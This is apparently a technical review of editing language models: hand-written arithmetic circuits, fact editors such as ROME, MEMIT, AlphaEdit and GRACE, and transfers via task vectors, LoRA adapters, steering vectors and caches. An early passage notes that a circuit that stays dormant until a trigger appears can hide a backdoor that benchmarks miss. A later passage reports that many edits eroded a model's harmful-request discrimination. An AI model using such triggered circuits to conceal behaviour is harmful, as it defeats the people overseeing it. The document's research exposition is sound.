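Rivadeneira Quintero planned to compare the modules with an exact solver running as an external program but left the solver out of the final test. An earlier experiment suggests that exact arithmetic improves scores only modestly, whether it runs inside the model or outside it. On GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, giving Qwen2.5-1.5B a perfect calculator for addition and subtraction raised its score from 23.5 to 28.25 per cent. In Sah's study, installing the circuit raised Granite's score on ordinary school word problems from 73.2 to 74.2 per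 cent. The gains were small because both models mostly fail at working out which calculation to do.

For now, a tool call is the better choice wherever the operator permits one. Written circuits are more useful for research, since researchers know what each part should do. A circuit that stays inactive until its trigger appears is also a good way to hide a backdoor, and Sah warns that ordinary benchmarks cannot reliably detect one.

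These circuits have been added only to language models with at most about 4 billion weights, and none of the studies has been peer reviewed. In each study, the new component's computation and the form of input that should start it could be specified exactly. Sah's work on a third model, Google's 42-layer Gemma 4 E4B, shows how much still depends on the model. Some of its later layers share their attention keys and values, and a simple logic circuit placed there was right only 47.9 per cent of the time. The same circuit was exact in earlier layers, but a full calculator for that model is unfinished.

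## Writing facts into a model's weights

Engineers can't derive the weights for a fact such as "the test server listens on port 9090" from a rule, as they can for addition. Instead, they have to work out how a trained network stores similar facts and add the new one in the same form. The best-known methods date from 2022 to 2024, and most change the same kind of matrix in the MLP layers.

### A matrix as a memory

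*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, which produces the layer's output, as an associative memory. This idea goes back to 1972. The key, $k$, is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of a subject's name. The matrix maps it to the value, $v$, a vector that carries the information retrieved about the subject. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention.

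The simplest memory of this kind is a sum of products, one for each stored pair:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W k_j = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j)$$

If every key has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the product $k_i^\top k_j$ is zero unless $i = j$, and the matrix returns exactly $v_j$. But a matrix can hold only as many such keys as it has columns, and a language model can recall facts about far more subjects than that. Real keys therefore overlap, and a lookup returns the right value mixed with a little of many others.

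### ROME, one fact at a time

Meng and colleagues used this view to build an editor called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They first looked for the layer where recall happens, using a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its activations. In a second run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model would probably fail to predict "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, to see how much of the lost probability of "Seattle" came back.

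Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLP layers wrote at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for the attention layers. ROME therefore edits an MLP layer in the middle of the network, using the key at the last token of the subject's name.

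For the port example, the edit has three steps:

1. **Compute the key.** Run the model on texts that end in "the test server", each with a different random opening, and average the intermediate numbers at the last token. Meng and colleagues used 50 openings of 2 to 10 tokens.
2. **Compute the value.** Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model continue "The test server listens on port" with "9090" when it replaces the layer's output at "server". A second term in the objective penalises changes to the way the model continues "The test server is a", so that the subject keeps its other properties.
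3. **Write the pair into the matrix.** This step needs no training, because it has an exact solution.

To derive that solution, let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the existing keys and values, and assume that training has already made $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$ as small as possible. Then $WC = VK^\top$, where $C = KK^\top$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a scale factor that cancels out later. Nobody has the full list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. The new matrix $W'$ should keep the same error as small as it can while satisfying $W'k = v$ exactly. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for this constraint, the condition for a minimum is

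$$W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Subtracting $WC = VK^\top$ leaves $(W'-W)C = \Lambda k^\top$, and therefore $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$. The constraint $W'k = v$ then determines $\Lambda$, which gives the ROME update:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

Two dimensions are enough to show what the update does to other memories. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let the edit be $k = (1, 0)$ with $v = (1, 1)$. The missing part, $v - Wk$, is $(0, 1)$, and the new matrix is

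$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

It maps $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, as intended. The key $(0, 1)$ is at right angles to the edited one and still returns $(0, 1)$. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with the edited one, and its value moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.6, 1.4)$. If this is the key for the production server, the production server has acquired 60 per cent of the change meant for the test server. This is interference between memories. For any other key $q$, its size is

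$$(W'-W)\,q = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1} q}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The covariance reduces interference for keys that come up often. Suppose the sample of ordinary text contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ once each and $(0.6, 0.8)$ nine times. The same edit now moves $(0.6, 0.8)$ only to about $(0.6, 0.89)$. But the rare key $(0, 1)$, which the edit did not affect before, now returns about $(0, 0.36)$. The formula has shifted the damage to a key that, judging by the sample, will rarely be queried.

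To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert that a model initially rates as less likely than the truth. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. This test is more lenient than requiring the model to write the answer out, so it produces higher success rates. In 7,500 separate edits of GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100 per cent of the edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, which the edit should leave alone, the true answer had the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements also scored 100 per cent on the edited prompts, but only 40.4 per cent on neighbouring subjects.

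After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL filled in consequences that sounded plausible but had no basis. It described him as a physician who worked with Joseph Lister and, in another continuation, as the inventor of the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers judged text from models edited with ROME to be more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning.

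### Choosing a layer

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. The researchers took this as evidence that tracing shows where the model stores facts.

Hase and co-authors tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and rejected it. Causal tracing did not help identify the best MLP layer to edit, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did. A middle layer may still be a good default for facts in general, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help locate the best place to edit it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough change at one layer can outweigh what the model recalls at another.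 A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the old fact was stored in the edited layer.

A trace can also mislead because of how many layers the researcher restores at once. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, preprint, October 2026) traced facts in LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Restoring ten adjacent layers at a time made layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25 seem important. Tests of single layers showed that the effect of layers 18 to 25 was only a sum of many small, redundant contributions. The first layer's attention and the next eight MLP layers together recovered 94 per cent of the effect, but no individual MLP layer accounted for more than about 3 per cent, so it would be a mistake to look for a single layer that holds a fact in this model.

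### From one fact to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with each other when engineers apply many in a row. MEMIT, from Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes a whole batch together. It drops the requirement that each new pair must be exact and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs. With the new keys and values as the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$, the change to one matrix is

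$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, typically 15,000. A larger $\lambda$ protects old memories more and makes the new ones less exact. If $C_0$ is the identity matrix in the two-dimensional example, the edited key returns $(1, 0.5)$, which is half of the intended change, and the overlapping key moves to $(0.6, 1.1)$ instead of $(0.6, 1.4)$.

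MEMIT recovers much of this lost accuracy by spreading the change over several layers, so that each matrix needs only a small edit. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits six layers. For each fact, it first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after the last of the six. It then edits the first layer to supply a sixth of the necessary change. That edit alters what later layers receive, so MEMIT runs the model again before editing the second layer to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until the sixth layer supplies whatever remains.

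In 2022, MEMIT greatly increased the number of facts that could be written into a model. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, it scored 98.9 per cent on the edited prompts, 88.6 per cent on paraphrases and 73.7 per cent on neighbouring subjects, where the unedited model scored 83.5 per cent. ROME, applied one fact at a time, began to deteriorate at 32 edits. At 10,000 it scored about 50 per cent on all three measures, the same as a model with no preference between the old and new answers. The MEMIT run took about seven and a half hours.

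Facts rarely arrive in one batch, however. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues dealt with a continuing series of edits by restricting the directions in which an update can change the matrix. They collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and found the directions that these keys hardly use. If $K_0$ holds the collected keys and $\hat U$ the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues close to zero, then $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ is a projection onto those directions. Any update of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies

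$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = WK_0$$

so the collected keys return the same values as before. The equation is exact only if the eigenvalues are exactly zero. In practice they rarely are, so AlphaEdit uses every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01, and the protection is approximate. The objective also penalises large updates and any change to the results of earlier edits.

In the two-dimensional example, completely protecting $(0.6, 0.8)$ leaves only the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ for the update. Without the penalty on large updates, the edited key still returns $(1, 1)$ and the protected key's output doesn't change. But $(0, 1)$, which was not among the protected keys, now returns $(0, 0.25)$. If the engineer also protected $(0, 1)$, the two protected keys would span the plane, leaving no direction for an edit.

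Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Meta's Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on the edited prompts, while MEMIT scored 65.7 and ROME 64.4. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6 per cent, so AlphaEdit's advantage was much smaller. Even with AlphaEdit, Llama 3's score for neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. This drop is consistent with the proof, which covers a neighbour only if its key was in the sample.

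GRACE, introduced by Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) in *Aging with GRACE*, attaches a table to one layer of a model without changing the weight matrix. Each row holds a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that reached the layer when the model made an error. The value is a vector that gradient descent adjusts over 100 steps until the model gives the right answer. When a new input reaches the layer, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as usual. In a text-writing model, the replacement happens only at the last token of the prompt.

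This makes interference all or nothing. The keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ are about 0.89 apart, so a row with the first key and a radius of 0.5 doesn't affect the second. With a radius of 1, the second key would return the first key's value in full. GRACE adjusts the radii as edits come in. If a new edit falls close to an existing row with the same answer, GRACE expands that row's radius to cover the new edit. If the answers differ, it adds a row and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

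GRACE stores corrections in a table and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. After it made 1,392 corrections to false sentences in GPT-2 XL, the model's perplexity on ordinary web text was 15.84, close to its original 15.98. After the same edits with ROME, it was 30.28. GRACE also reduced perplexity on the corrected sentences from 132.7 to 7.14, but it needed 1,341 table rows, nearly one per edit, because almost every correction was unique. On a question-answering task with many shared answers, 137 rows covered 1,000 edits. The table does little to connect a new fact with anything else the model has learned.

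### Damage from long sequences of edits

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how a repeatedly edited model gradually loses earlier edits and other facts, then collapses. With ROME, every new edit succeeded until the collapse, so an engineer who checked only the latest edit would have had no warning. The score on neighbouring subjects was more informative because it declined throughout. MEMIT failed on some individual edits, but its gradual phase lasted much longer than ROME's in a sequence of up to 2,000 edits on GPT-J.

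AlphaEdit's original tests went up to 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, preprint, June 2026) repeated them and continued to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edited prompts for which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
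| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The results at 2,000 edits closely match those in the original paper. At 5,000, all four models score near 50 per cent, as a model with no preference would, and their scores on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects are also near 50. GPT-J's recovery between 5,000 and 10,000 edits is hard to explain, since nobody repaired the model in between. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an artefact of the evaluation. An artefact seems quite possible, because GPT-J's scores on six general language tasks declined only gradually over the same range.

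The evidence of damage to Llama 3 8B is more consistent. Its F1 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 after 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous, with a sharp decline after about 5,000 edits. An organisation that used factual edits for years could therefore weaken a model's refusals without editing anything related to safety.

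Whether AlphaEdit works depends on the host model. After 2,000 edits, it scored 99.8 per cent on Qwen2.5 3B but only 45.3 per cent on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is Gemma's extra normalisation step, which rescales the output of each MLP layer before it enters the residual stream. This is plausible, because AlphaEdit's calculation depends on values reaching the residual stream unchanged, but the two did not test it separately. Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 48.9 per cent, which they attribute partly to the way it combines several matrices into one. But Phi-3 scored near 50 per cent even before editing, when the other models clearly favoured the true answers, so it is unclear whether the edit or the test failed.

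Suresh and Hariharan also found that models edited with AlphaEdit wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though their probability scores were excellent. Part of the problem was a bug in the released code, which mishandled prompts of different lengths. Using a standard text generator seemed to fix this for unedited models, but the edited ones remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the cause was another bug or the editing itself.

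Individual edits are also harder to separate after a long series. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that edits were separable when their number was moderate.

### Consequences that do not follow

A developer who knows the test server's new port can combine it with the host name to give the full address. She can also say which server is on port 9090 without learning a second fact. In 2024, Cohen, Biran and colleagues called such consequences of an edit its ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. Other benchmarks use multi-hop questions, whose answers require a chain of two or more facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a model may name him correctly but fail to name the prime minister's wife.

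Reverse questions fail partly because the model reads from left to right, so its vectors at "the test server" can include information only from that phrase and the words before it. ROME stores the new port under a key computed from those vectors. The question "Which server listens on port 9090?" does not contain the phrase, so the model never produces the key or retrieves the stored value. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022 and noted that the reverse association needs a separate edit.

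Guo and colleagues found that the key is composed differently in masked diffusion models such as LLaDA-8B. Attention in the first layer brings the wording of the relation into the subject's position, wherever that wording appears in the sentence. When they let the subject tokens attend only to the relation, 84 per cent of this attention layer's effect remained. A single fact therefore has a range of keys, depending on the phrasing and on whether the question names the subject or the object. An edit that uses only one of these keys will fail for many questions about the fact.

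The proposed remedy, Multi-View Edit, makes many versions of the new statement by masking different parts of it. Some versions hide the object, some also hide part of the relation, and others show the new object and hide the subject. The method averages the keys from all the versions in one direction and finds a single value that works for all of them. It then does the same for the reverse direction and spreads both changes over several early MLP layers. On a benchmark with reverse questions, it raised accuracy from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in Dream-7B, both diffusion models. Published editors for left-to-right models gained less than three points.

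On two benchmarks, the edits succeeded on at least 97.6 per cent of the edited prompts. But when the models had to answer natural questions in their own words, only 32.5 per cent of LLaDA's previously wrong answers and 44.6 per cent of Dream's became at least partly correct. Covering more phrasings helps, but most of these answers still didn't improve.

### Training on stories instead of statements

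Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that edits are shallow because the model receives the new fact as an isolated statement, with nothing to connect it to anything else. They tested an alternative on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model many times larger than those in most editing studies, and on Llama 3.1 70B.

Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling is now chief executive of McDonald's. Google's Gemini 3 first writes a short background story about the appointment. The model under edit then proposes facts it already has about McDonald's, such as its slogan, and writes questions that require both those facts and the new one, such as "What is the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling leads?" An automatic filter removes questions that someone could answer without the new fact.

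Next, one copy of the model acts as a teacher and answers the questions with the story in front of it. A second copy, the student, usually sees only the question, because the training procedure removes the story 90 per cent of the time. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter on the student to bring its predictions close to the teacher's. In symbols, for a story $c$, a question $q$ and a response $r$, it minimises

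$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\Vert\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights and $\theta'$ for the same weights with the adapter. Afterwards the student answers without the story. This is closer to a short course of training than to a ROME edit, although the original weights stay as they were.

Gao and colleagues built a test set, FictBio, around realistic changes such as new officials, chief executives and headquarters. The new people are fictional, so the model cannot already know about them. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-32B answered correctly when it had to reply without reasoning step by step.

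| Method | New fact, reworded question | Multi-hop question | Question needing two or three new facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 76.3 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 | 80.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 | 88.4 |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 | 91.7 |
| Teacher and student, multi-hop questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 90.4 |

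After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to more than 90 per cent of questions in their original wording, but it could use the new fact in only about one in 23 multi-hop questions. Gao and colleagues report that edited facts were especially hard to use when the model reasoned step by step. This matters for current models, which do much of their work in long chains of reasoning and need to use facts partway through.

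The table supports a narrower conclusion about the new method than the paper's title suggests. By far the largest improvement comes from replacing a matrix edit with training on reworded questions, since even plain fine-tuning reaches 86.5 per cent on multi-hop questions. With the same teacher and student, changing from direct to multi-hop questions adds another 5 points, or 9 when the answer depends on several new facts. That comparison changes the questions, so it doesn't measure how much the stories contribute. The gain was larger on MQuAKE-CF, a benchmark of counterfactual changes, where Gao and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 90 per cent over the best alternative.

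### The same fact in the prompt

An operator can also put the new fact in the prompt each time instead of changing the weights. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this on CounterFact with one fact at a time. When the prompt for Llama 3 8B contained the plain statement, the new answer was more probable than the old one on all the edited prompts and on 89.4 per cent of paraphrases. But the model also applied the statement to other subjects, and the score for neighbouring subjects fell from 89.4 to 49.4 per cent, lower than after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to the same kind of model.

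Earlier work dealt with this by adding 32 examples of when to use a new fact and when to ignore it, which made the prompt very long. Youssef and colleagues replaced the examples with a few special tokens before and after the statement, and trained the vectors for these tokens to have the same effect. This raised the paraphrase score to 99.8 per cent and the score for neighbouring subjects to 88.6 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B, the prompts averaged 58 tokens instead of 959. Training the tokens for that model took about 15.5 hours, but they then work for any new fact.

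Interference returned when the prompt contained many edits. When 100 other edits separated the relevant statement from the question, Llama 3 still preferred the new answer on every edited prompt in a sample of 1,000, but its score for neighbouring subjects dropped from 90.2 to 74.8 per cent.

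## Transferring skills and memory as weights, activations and caches

The edits so far began with a rule or statement that someone had to turn into numbers. Often the numbers already exist, for example in a fine-tuned copy of the model, or in the same model while it has a document in its context. Engineers can copy weight changes, activations and attention caches into a host. These are easiest to copy between instances of the same model. In a separately trained model, the same numbers usually mean something different, so someone has to build a translation first.

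### Task vectors and adapters

Suppose an engineer has fine-tuned one copy of a model to write database queries and wants the same skill in another copy. The simplest transfer subtracts the original weights $\theta_0$ from the fine-tuned weights $\theta^*$ and adds the difference to the other copy:

$$\tau = \theta^* - \theta_0 \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{other}} + \lambda\tau$$

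The difference $\tau$ is a task vector, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.62, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.12. If the same weight is 0.55 in a copy trained for a different job, adding the task vector at full strength ($\lambda = 1$) raises it to 0.67. Engineers can also subtract a task vector or merge several. As *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes, this arithmetic usually assumes that all the copies started from the same $\theta_0$.

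A full task vector is as large as the model, whereas a LoRA adapter stores only the two thin matrices in $W + BA$. In the notation of *PRISP* (2026), a paper on personalising models, $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ and $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$, so the adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers. At rank 8, that makes 65,536 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or about 0.4 per cent of the original. For an input $x$, the host computes $Wx + B(Ax)$. $A$ reduces the input to eight numbers, and $B$ turns those into a change in the output. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, says that the adapter adds no delay when the model runs, because engineers can add $BA$ to $W$ beforehand. A server can also switch quickly between tasks, since the tasks share nearly all their weights.

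### Generating an adapter from a text

An ordinary adapter needs its own training run. *Text-to-LoRA*, by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, describes a hypernetwork, a second network that takes a plain-language description of a task and outputs an adapter in a single pass. After training on nine existing adapters, it produced versions that matched them on the corresponding tests. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* reports that the generated adapters averaged 74.0 per cent on eight benchmarks, against 75.8 per cent for adapters trained on each task. Performance on new tasks depended on how closely they resembled the training data.

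A description only has to tell the hypernetwork which skill to produce, whereas a document contains particular facts that the adapter must preserve. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, extended the method to documents as follows:

1. The unmodified host reads the document, and the software keeps the activations from every layer.
2. For each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to these activations. A text of any length up to about 8,000 tokens becomes eight vectors.
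3. Two further components turn each vector into a row of $A$ and a column of $B$.
4. For a longer document, the hypernetwork does the same for each chunk and stacks the results, so the rank of the adapter grows with the length of the text.

The adapter changes the second matrix of each MLP layer, which is also the matrix that ROME edits. Training uses a teacher and a student, as with the background stories, but it adjusts the hypernetwork $H_\phi$ over a large collection of documents $c$, questions $q$ and responses $r$, and leaves the host alone:

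$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\Vert\, p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(r \mid q)\big)\Big]$$

The host in the main experiment was Google's gemma-2-2b-it, and the hypernetwork had 309 million trainable weights. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with a generated adapter and no passage achieved 82.5 per cent of the unmodified model's score with the passage in its prompt. The table compares methods on a sample of 100 questions, with scores scaled so that the model reading the passage gets 100.

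| Method | Relative score | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself, as an upper limit | 98.8 | 8.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6 | 0.09 |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0 | 631 |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6 | 129 |

Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation would outperform the hypernetwork if it used hundreds or thousands of questions per passage, but would take much longer. They also suspect the adapters make the model treat every later question as being about the document. That would be poor locality, which the SQuAD score can't measure because every SQuAD question is about its passage.

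In another test, similar to the port example, they hid a sentence giving a four-digit "magic number" in a long distracting text and turned the whole text into an adapter. They had trained the hypernetwork on texts of at most 256 tokens, but the adapted model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, even though the host can read only 8,000 tokens at a time.

In *Internalizer*, a preprint from the company Interval, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9 per cent of tokens correctly with only a three-word instruction in its context, compared with 63.4 per cent for the unmodified model. In this test, the software supplies the correct preceding tokens at each step, so the unmodified model can guess many tokens from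 the text so far, and a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. The result shows that the approach works on a very large model, but answering questions without the document would be a harder test.

Other projects store skills in this way. Devine and colleagues describe LatentSkill, which turns the skill files of agent frameworks into adapters and outperformed putting the same files in the prompt, though only on one model with 8 billion weights. *vSFT* (2026), a preprint on agents that update their weights after spoken-style feedback from a supervisor, notes the practical advantage that people can store and revise the text, and the software can generate an adapter only when it needs one. A reader can then inspect the text that produced the edit, but cannot inspect the edit itself.

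### Activations

To copy an activation, engineers usually record a difference between two kinds of prompt. They run the model on $N$ pairs of prompts, for instance the same question in German and in English, and average the difference between the residual streams at one layer. They then add the result, a steering vector, whenever they want the behaviour:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(p_i^{+}) - h(p_i^{-})\big] \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

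Here $h$ is the stream at the chosen layer and $\alpha$ is the strength. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) builds its vectors this way from parallel questions and adds them at the last token of the prompt. A positive $\alpha$ shifts processing towards English, and a negative one shifts it towards the original language. The software has to add the vector again in every computation where it should act. But the effect can outlast a single step, because later layers compute the steered token's keys and values from the altered stream, and these stay in the cache.

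*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested such vectors on three models, three datasets and 19 languages. Steering raised accuracy across languages without training, compared with the same model given the same examples in its prompt but no added vector. Vectors from one dataset also helped on others and in related languages. The study changed only one layer at a time and always used English as the source.

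A steering vector can strengthen something the model already does, but it can't supply a missing skill. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a preprint, first used Turkish for a language-switching task, then moved to German because the model's Turkish was so limited. Studies also disagree about whether a simple difference of averages is the best way to build the vectors.

A steering vector is poorly suited to storing a fact because the formula adds $\alpha v$ whatever the input is, whereas a ROME edit adds its change in proportion to how well the input matches a stored key. A vector that makes the model write "9090" after "the test server listens on port" would also push it towards "9090" after "the production server listens on port", unless other software decided when to add the vector. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*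 (2025) similarly found that its vectors worked best on text like the text that had produced them, and attributed this to a vector capturing only one linear direction.

Adding a strong vector also weakens what the stream already held, because of normalisation. A vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it reduces the existing contents to about 71 per cent of their former strength. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adding a language vector at every token made the model worse at predicting text in other languages. To address this, the paper uses a gate that adds the vector only where certain features of the vector's language are already active.

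### Caches within one model

A cache is much larger, because it holds a key and a value for every token in every layer. After the model has read a manual, the software can save the cache and load it later. The model then attends to the stored entries as if it had just read the manual. The result is the same as rereading the manual only if the model, the tokens, their positions and all the text before them are the same, because each entry depends on all of these.

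An experiment in *Cache-to-Cache*, by Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), illustrates this dependence. A model answered 58.4 per cent of test questions correctly without worked examples in its prompt and 63.4 per cent with them. In a third condition, the model read the examples and the question, but the software deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered. Accuracy was 62.3 per cent. Most of the benefit remained in the cache entries for the question, so deleting a document's entries does not remove all of its influence.

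A saved cache can be large. In gpt-oss-120b, the cache for a 10,000-token manual holds 10.24 million numbers in each layer that attends to the whole text. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces such a cache with a shorter one trained by gradient descent. According to its follow-up, *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), the model writes questions and answers about each part of the text. Teacher-and-student training on these questions then adjusts only the numbers in the short cache, which the student uses in place of the text. The trained cache is 10 to 100 times shorter than the original. If it were 50 times shorter, the manual's cache would take up 200 token positions and hold about 205,000 numbers in each of those layers.

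*Cartridges* also stored the same material as a LoRA for comparison. The cache performed better, both on tasks close to the training material and on others. Doc-to-LoRA is far faster for a new document, so the choice between the two methods depends partly on how often people will use the document after the cache is trained. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), a preliminary study of what these caches contain, describes the keys as routers that different Cartridges can share, which fits the role of keys in attention.

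### Why copied numbers lose their meaning

Training doesn't settle which position in a vector represents which feature. For example, two models might have residual streams of only two numbers. In model A, the first number represents how formal a text is and the second how French it is. Model B stores the same two features in the opposite order.

A's steering vector for French is $(0, 1)$. Added to B's stream, it makes the text more formal. Changes to weights go wrong in a similar way. The matrix

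$$\tau_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

adds the second number to the first, so in A it makes French text more formal. In B it makes formal text more French. A cache can misdirect attention. B looks for French tokens with the query $(1, 0)$, but A has stored the key $(0, 1)$ for a French token and $(1, 0)$ for a formal one. The dot products are 0 and 1, so B attends to the formal token and takes its value. None of these operations produces an error message.

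The problem in this example has an exact fix. Let $P$ be the matrix that swaps two numbers. B can then use the steering vector $Pv$, the weight change $P\tau_A P^\top$, and keys and values multiplied by $P$.

Real models rarely differ by a simple swap of positions. A feature is usually spread over many positions, so aligning two models takes something closer to a rotation, and even that may fit badly. In the *WeightCode* experiments, weight changes copied between separately trained networks without such an alignment gave almost no benefit.

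Different architectures add other mismatches. If the host's stream is wider than the source's, there aren't enough numbers to copy. If one model has 24 layers and the other 36, researchers have to decide which layers correspond. Fu and colleagues match the last layers and count backwards, so layer 1 of the shorter model pairs with layer 13 of the longer. Devine and colleagues use relative depth, which would pair the first layers with each other. Models also divide text differently, so "9090" could be one token in one model and four in another. Fu and colleagues convert each of the receiving model's tokens back to text, split that text with the other model's tokenizer, and choose the token that covers the most characters.

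### Fitting a translation

If engineers have vectors for the same concepts in two models, they can look for a matrix that maps one set onto the other. With A's vectors as the columns of $X$ and B's as the columns of $Y$, the best rotation (reflections included) solves the orthogonal Procrustes problem. For two models of equal width,

$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert RX - Y\rVert^2, \qquad R = UV^\top \;\text{ where }\; YX^\top = USV^\top$$

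In the two-number example, the vectors for formality and French are enough to give $R = P$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a preprint that compares language and vision models, fits such a map on one set of concepts and uses it to steer the receiving model towards concepts left out of the fit. It compares the result with the receiver's own vector, a random direction and a map fitted on mismatched pairs. These controls matter because a strong push in any direction will change a model's output. The paper concludes that the models agree approximately up to a rotation.

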